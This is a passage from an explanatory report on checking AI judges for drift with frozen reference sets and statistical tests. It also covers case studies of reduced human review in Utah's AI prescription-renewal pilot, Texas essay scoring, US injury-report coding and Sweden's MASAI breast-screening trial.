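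A team can build the set most easily before it cuts review. In the running example, a team that checks only 100 outputs a day would need more than three months to find the 200 bad ones that full checking finds in a day.

Suppose the set includes 200 bad outputs and the old judge caught 100 of them. A new version catches 80. It misses 30 that the old version caught and catches 10 that the old version missed. Only these 40 changed verdicts bear on whether the two versions have the same sensitivity. If they do, the changes should split about evenly between the two directions. A test published by Quinn McNemar in 1947 compares the split with chance:

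z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) = 3.2

A z value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so the new version is probably less sensitive. Comparing 50% with 40% as if they came from separate samples would give a z of only 2.0.

Li tested how quickly continuous monitoring with a frozen set of answers detects a change of judge. The set had 200 human-rated answers from AI assistants, and the current judge rescored one of them for every five new answers. When Li replaced the original judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 new answers. With 50 frozen answers and one rescoring for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

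A frozen set that is too small can also lead the team to misidentify why scores changed. In another of Li's tests, the product's scores fell because the judge became harsher. The method always attributed the fall to the judge when it used the larger set, but attributed it to the product in 98 of 120 runs with the smaller one, because the alarm for new answers went off long before the alarm for the frozen set. The team might then withdraw a good update.

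*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes a test of about 200 calls before deploying a new judge. The team first checks whether the new judge still distinguishes good items from bad, and doesn't deploy it if most scores have collapsed to one value. The team then checks whether the ranking has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version. If so, the team should rescore the old items or keep the old judge. If only the general level of scores has shifted, the team can adjust the scores.

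The frozen items have to resemble the real ones. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold for 12.5% of the 48 frozen proposals but 33% of a larger pool. For Gemma, the change looked larger on the frozen proposals than it was. Researchers had chosen some of the frozen proposals because they were clearly good or flawed. A random sample of real outputs, with extra bad ones added and the results weighted to correct for them, would measure drift more accurately.

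### How frozen sets age

A frozen set gradually stops representing current outputs. If users begin asking about a new subject, or the system starts making a new kind of mistake, the judge can still score perfectly on the frozen set while missing the new errors, so the set can't replace a random audit.

People may also adjust the judge's instructions until it does well on the frozen set, which makes its score there too optimistic. A new model may also have seen the items before. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. This doesn't prove the proposals were in its training data, but it is a good reason to keep a frozen set private.

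The labels can also go out of date. If a company tightens its rules on medical advice, an answer that reviewers correctly passed last year may no longer be acceptable. Li notes that disagreement with the old labels is then no longer clear evidence that the judge has drifted, and recommends relabelling the set periodically.

To find out whether reviewers' standards have shifted, the team can mix some old outputs into the normal queue without saying which they are. It helps if the reviewers haven't seen these outputs before. Suppose they relabel 300 outputs and change 17 of the labels. If 9 go from pass to fail and 8 from fail to pass, the reviewers are probably just inconsistent. If 15 go from pass to fail and only 2 the other way, McNemar's formula gives a z of 3.2, so they have probably become stricter.

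The team can renew the set by replacing a quarter of it every three months with outputs from the latest random audits. It can use the remaining three-quarters to compare each new judge with the last one. It should run both judges on the new items too, since those are most likely to reveal a problem with current outputs.

### Drift and ordinary inconsistency

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, even when nothing about it has changed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how reliably 18 models answer 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question.

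That fall doesn't mean the models got worse during the test, because four attempts that each have an independent 97% chance of success will all succeed only 88.5% of the time. The consistency requirement also covers variants of a question, so the 86% reflects more than variation between runs. But it still shows how inconsistent models with a high average can be.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge. If a judge makes random errors on 3% of outputs, two runs of the same version will disagree on up to 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8% of them. Measured rates are similar. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. A 5% difference between this month's verdicts and last month's may therefore come entirely from random error.

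Some published figures for drift don't separate it from ordinary variation between runs. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots to score the same items day after day. For four of the model settings, scores 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. The paper's formula doesn't subtract the difference between two runs on the same day, so an unchanged but inconsistent chatbot would also appear to drift.

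The variation between several runs of the old version on the frozen set should be the baseline for measuring drift. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* found that moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 changed 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, only 12 percentage points more than rerunning a single version. For the move from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the difference was 35 points.

Ordinary inconsistency causes less trouble in a random audit because each check compares one verdict with one reviewer's label, so the usual 3% disagreement rate and the control limits already include random errors. These errors matter more when the team compares two sets of verdicts on the same outputs. The team should make the repeated baseline runs while the old version is still available, because a provider may withdraw it soon after releasing the new one.

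## What happened where human review was reduced

Few organisations that let AI approve or grade things have published enough data for outsiders to check whether they cut human review too early. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is better documented than most, because the state has released the contract, some results and its correspondence with critics. But as of August 2026, physicians were still checking every renewal, so the published results describe AI and physicians working together. Programmes in school testing, injury statistics and breast screening have cut review, and they relied on different kinds of evidence.

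### Utah's plan

Doctronic offers AI health advice and video visits with doctors. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to pay it $4 to renew a prescription for any of about 190 common medicines. The patient verifies their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The AI compares the photo with Surescripts, a record of dispensed prescriptions, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the request to a physician. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

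Doctronic's AI is the judge. It passes a request by recommending renewal and fails it by escalating. A miss is a renewal it should not have recommended, and a false alarm is an unnecessary escalation.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, divides the pilot into three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, physicians review every AI renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
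- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses escalated cases every quarter.

Accounts differ on whether the 250 covers the whole pilot or each type of medicine, but the current rule is 250 per medication group. The original agreement set a single total of 250 patients. The state later changed it, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so that each group moves to the second phase separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. In April, the Deseret News (2026) reported that the system had to refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes. The published change concerns only the move out of the first phase, not the 1,000 later reviews.

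Accounts of the second phase also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes this phase as a check of 10% of cases, but under the agreement physicians review every renewal.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before review is reduced, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum for any of these rates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a clinical AI tool must ordinarily meet a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring. Without a published number, outsiders can't tell what result would have kept Doctronic in the first phase.

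### The 99.2% match before launch

Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study.

A match in 496 of 500 cases has a 95% interval of 98.0% to 99.7%, so sampling error is a minor concern. A bigger concern is that none of the cases were prescription renewals. Urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether a medicine the patient has taken for months or years still suits them. The relevant evidence may be a blood test or a hospital visit that the patient doesn't mention.

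The standard for a match also seems to have been lenient. The AI and the clinician differed on the leading diagnosis in 95 cases but on the treatment plan in only 4, so in at least 91 cases their plans counted as the same despite different diagnoses. That may be reasonable for minor illnesses, many of which have similar treatments, but a match by this standard is little evidence of whether the AI would notice that a heart medicine had become unsafe.

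### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered 31% overly cautious, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* also reports.

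These percentages imply the following table for every 1,000 requests, if a physician's wish for more information counts as a reason not to renew yet:

| Physician's view | AI recommends renewal | AI escalates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal appropriate | 655 | 87 | 742 |
| Not yet appropriate | 65 | 193 | 258 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The physicians agreed with the AI on 848 requests overall, or 85%. The AI escalated 193 of the 258 requests that physicians would not have renewed straight away (75% sensitivity), and its specificity was 88%.

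When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. The company's better-known figure, 97%, is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of the two physicians considered appropriate. By that standard, the 65 misses in the table fall to 22 and the sensitivity rises to 90%, although the AI's verdicts are the same.

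Second physicians reviewed only the cases where the first physician had objected to the AI's decision, which is the one-sided adjudication described earlier. A second review of the other 91% might have turned up objections too. Two physicians would both approve at most 91% of the renewals, since the first had already objected to the rest. The second physicians were also reviewing a colleague's objection rather than giving a blind second opinion.

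The gap between 91% and 97% shows how much physicians differ. Colleagues disagreed with about two-thirds of the first physicians' objections, so some of the AI's apparent errors probably reflect individual physicians' caution.

All the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, which also rated how serious the disagreements were, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, none of the reported cases was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. A physician had to authorise every renewal, so this record is good evidence about the combined process, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had sent the renewals itself.

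Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more requests, given how many escalations were overly cautious. If the system approved all the requests it had escalated out of excess caution and nothing else changed, the share recommended for renewal would rise from 72% to about 81%. But a more permissive system would probably also approve some unsuitable requests. The earlier reviews would be weaker evidence about it, because it would in effect be a different system from the one reviewed. The state welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

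### January to September

On October 22, 2026, the public radio station KUER published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them. Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Of the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 had safety concerns and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

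How bad 13 is depends on how many renewals physicians reviewed, which Nonalgorithmic does not give. If they reviewed 600, the rate would be 2.2%. If they reviewed 72% of the 2,317 requests, matching the earlier share of recommendations, it would be 0.8%. If they reviewed about 430, it would be 3%, which would fit the company's claim of 97% agreement.

Doctronic says it has had no adverse events. The agreement requires it to report any harmful outcome it learns of, but a patient who has a bad reaction may go to an emergency department and never tell the company. Ten volunteer clinicians have begun reviewing the results for the state. Earlier in the year, Stanford professor Michelle Mello had criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

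The volume of renewals also limits how soon the pilot can move on. Nine groups with 250 filled prescriptions each would need a total of 2,250. If only renewals completed by the AI count, fewer than 600 could have qualified at most two groups by the end of September, and only if those two accounted for most of the renewals.

Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the pilot was still in its first phase, and no later public account reports a move to the second. The initial 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the state had to decide on any extension. On November 19, Nonalgorithmic was still describing the service as available.

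### The board's objection and the missing records

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

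The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. They promised that it would move to the next phase only if it was consistently safe, and invited the board to examine the rates of agreement and escalation. This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it didn't settle whether agreement between the AI and the company's physicians would be adequate evidence for withdrawing those physicians later.

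The main difficulty is that the AI, its escalation rules and the reviewing physicians may all lack the same information. Jaiswal and colleagues argued in JAMA Internal Medicine in August that public materials do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. The 97% figure has the same limitation, because the reviewing physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail but neither the patient's answers nor the pharmacy record shows it, the AI may recommend renewal and the physician may agree, and the case would then count as a success.

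The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) acknowledges that a dispensing record lacks laboratory values, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses, and any note that a doctor has stopped a medicine or changed its dose. It also acknowledges that this history matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The memorandum nevertheless recommends encouraging patients to share their health records, but not requiring it. Its best argument is that ordinary renewals often happen with little information too. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue, telehealth companies prescribe to patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can issue emergency refills from their own records. Requiring records would also exclude many people who have no regular doctor, and going without medicine has serious risks. Those are good reasons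 to compare the AI with actual rather than ideal practice. But the pilot has no comparison group, and the state hasn't measured how often conventional renewals are wrong, so the argument doesn't establish that the AI does as well.

The memorandum also relies on the claim that the pilot excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. But the list attached to the agreement includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, and according to Nonalgorithmic both require blood tests for safe use. The memorandum itself proposed requiring current laboratory results on file before the system releases some renewals of blood thinners. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, which the state has since done.

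Jaiswal and colleagues also questioned who would be responsible for errors. When a physician wrongly renews a prescription, a named, licensed and insured person is answerable. In the pilot, responsibility could fall on the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy or the patient. The state replies that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name and that patients keep their usual legal remedies. If that physician no longer sees individual renewals, however, they can be held responsible for an error but cannot catch it.

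### What 250 reviews can show

By the rule of three, 250 reviews without an error would put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 1.2%. If those reviews were spread evenly over nine drug groups, each group would have about 28, and its limit would be roughly 10%. Requiring 250 reviews per group instead of 250 in total was therefore a substantial improvement. Under the old rule, a group that made up 2% of requests would have had about five reviews before the AI began sending that group's renewals directly.

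Even 250 reviews is a small sample for a varied group. The list has more than 35 cardiovascular drugs, so an even spread would give each drug about seven reviews. But most would be for common drugs such as statins, and physicians might see no renewals for a rarely prescribed drug with greater risks.

Some errors have appeared in the reviews so far. If both physicians would reject 3% of all recommended renewals, a sample of 250 would contain seven or eight of these. Finding eight gives an interval of 1.6% to 6.2% for the true rate. This rules out a very poor system, but the upper end is nearly four times the lower. A system with a true rate of 5% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 97% agreement in 250 reviews.

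The 1,000 reviews in the second phase would narrow the interval considerably. At a 3% rate, reviewers would find about 30 unsuitable renewals, but only after the pharmacies had received them. Physicians could still call the patients, but review at that stage would limit harm much less than review before sending.

All 1,250 reviews together are a small sample for detecting rare, serious errors. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would have a 29% chance of never appearing in the sample, and one that occurs once in 5,000 would have a 78% chance. These calculations assume that physicians recognise every error they see, which the missing records make doubtful.

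The third phase has the weakest safeguards against a change in performance. Doctronic has received about 257 requests a month. Even if every request became a renewal, sampling 5–10% would give only 13 to 26 checks a month. A cumulative sum chart, the running total described earlier, needs about 420 checks to detect a rise in disagreement from 3% to 6%, which would take 16 to 32 months, longer than the agreement's initial term. Higher volumes would shorten the delay, but while volumes are low, a fixed minimum number of checks would be safer than a percentage. The third phase also has no set number of errors that would bring back full review, although the state can end the agreement at any time.

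### Essays in Texas

Texas redesigned its state school tests in 2023 to include many more written answers, which take people a long time to score. The following spring, it began using a computer program to score them first. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the state expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year and to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000 the year before.

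Before human review was reduced, the evidence for the scoring program was its agreement with human scorers. The state collected about 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds, and the program was trained to score answers as they would have. This approach is common in essay scoring, where the usual standard for agreement is a weighted kappa of at least 0.70.

The review that Texas kept is better designed than Utah's third phase. In Texas, people rescore about a quarter of the answers, including those on which the program has low confidence, those of a kind it doesn't recognise, and a random sample.

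Some school leaders distrusted the results after a limited trial in December 2023, when many more written answers received a zero. The state education agency denied that the program caused the increase. Many students who take the December test are retaking it, so a comparison with the spring results can't show whether the program was responsible. Independent scorers could find out by blindly rescoring a random sample of the zeros, mixed with other answers.

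Agreement with trained scorers is a more defensible standard here than in Utah, because an essay's score is largely what trained people would give it using the scoring guide, and no later event reveals the essay's true quality. But the scorers and the program can share a bias, such as rewarding length, and their agreement would not reveal it.

### Injury reports at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

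The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects about 300,000 descriptions of workplace injuries and illnesses a year. Staff used to read each one and assign codes for the worker's occupation, the type of injury, the body part affected, the event and its source. For the 2014 survey, the Bureau began using a program to assign some of the occupation codes. It then extended the program to the other codes in stages, and by the 2019 survey the program was assigning more than 85% of them. People still handle the cases in which the program's confidence is low.

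The Bureau had experts recode a sample of about 1,000 past cases to produce more reliable reference labels, then scored both the program and the original human codes against them. Alexander Measure, who led the work, reported in 2017 that a newer program based on a neural network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the manual process.

Measuring agreement with the original coders would have hidden this result, because their mistakes would have counted against the program. Expert labels showed the Bureau that replacing human coders would probably improve the data. They also let the Bureau compare the program with the process it was replacing, which Utah has not done.

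The program could do better on average and still be worse at recognising unusual jobs or injuries. The occupation system in use at the time had 840 detailed codes, so a sample of 1,000 cases has barely one case per code. The program also learned from past codes, so it may struggle with new hazards such as COVID-19, which was absent from every report before 2020. A mistake does less harm here than in medicine, since one wrong code slightly distorts a statistic, but a repeated error on a rare injury could hide a danger from the people who use the data to prevent accidents.

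### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested reduced human review by measuring what happened to patients. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Starting in 2021, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher-risk scans, the software's marks on suspicious areas.

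Retrospective studies had suggested that reducing human review could work. The researchers planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women and set the lowest acceptable cancer detection rate in advance, at 3 per 1,000 women screened. Lång and colleagues reported in The Lancet Oncology in 2023 that the rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, so the trial continued.

The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer found after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. Some interval cancers are misses by the radiologists and the AI, and others grew too late to be visible. The full results appeared in The Lancet in early 2026:

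| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer screen readings, and the rate of interval cancer was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 is within that. The result doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

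At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the cut was also more modest than that figure might suggest. The trial supports replacing the second reader for most scans, but not leaving the software to work alone. It took place in one region of Sweden, with one company's software and experienced radiologists, so clinics elsewhere, or those using a later version of the software, can't assume the same results. Some of the additional cancers found might never have caused harm, and it will take much longer to learn whether AI-supported screening changes the number of deaths.

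### Agreement, accuracy and outcomes

| Programme | Main evidence | Human review kept | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah renewals | Agreement with the company's physicians | Every renewal, as of August 2026 | Errors that the AI and physicians both miss |
| Texas essays | Agreement with human scorers | About a quarter of answers | Biases that people and the program share |
| Injury coding | Accuracy against experts' labels | Low-confidence cases | Rare codes and new hazards |
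| MASAI | Outcomes in a randomised trial | At least one radiologist per scan | Other software and other clinics |

Agreement rates are the easiest evidence to collect, because a team gets them from reviews it already does. But they could make Utah's AI look better than it is, and they would have made the injury-coding program look worse than it was. Breast-screening software would also look worse than it is if researchers treated ordinary double reading as correct, because a cancer that only the AI had flagged would count as a false alarm.

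Expert labels fix part of this problem if the experts have better information, more time or more skill than ordinary reviewers, but they don't reveal errors that nobody could detect from the material provided. In MASAI, waiting for interval cancers to appear revealed some that both the software and the radiologists had missed on the original scans.

Outcomes also reflect how people respond to the AI. A radiologist might search less carefully after seeing a low risk score, or more carefully after seeing a high one. The trial measured the combined result of these effects, but testing the software alone on old scans would miss both.

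Utah could not easily produce this kind of evidence for rare harms. Suppose one conventional renewal in 1,000 leads to serious harm. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate would need about 23,500 renewals in each group. At the pilot's current rate of 257 requests a month, filling both groups would take about 15 years. A much smaller trial could still show whether patients get their medicine sooner or miss fewer doses. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) included both among the benefits the pilot would track. In its update at about three months, the state acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

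The state could get better reference labels, however, by drawing 500 recommended renewals at random and asking independent physicians to assess them blind, with full health records. If 3% proved unsuitable, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points, and the state would learn how many of the unsuitable ones Doctronic's own physicians had approved. Patients who agree to share their records may differ from those who refuse or have no regular doctor, so the results might not apply to everyone. Even so, these reviews would test the critics' main objection directly, unlike another 500 reviews of the AI's own files.
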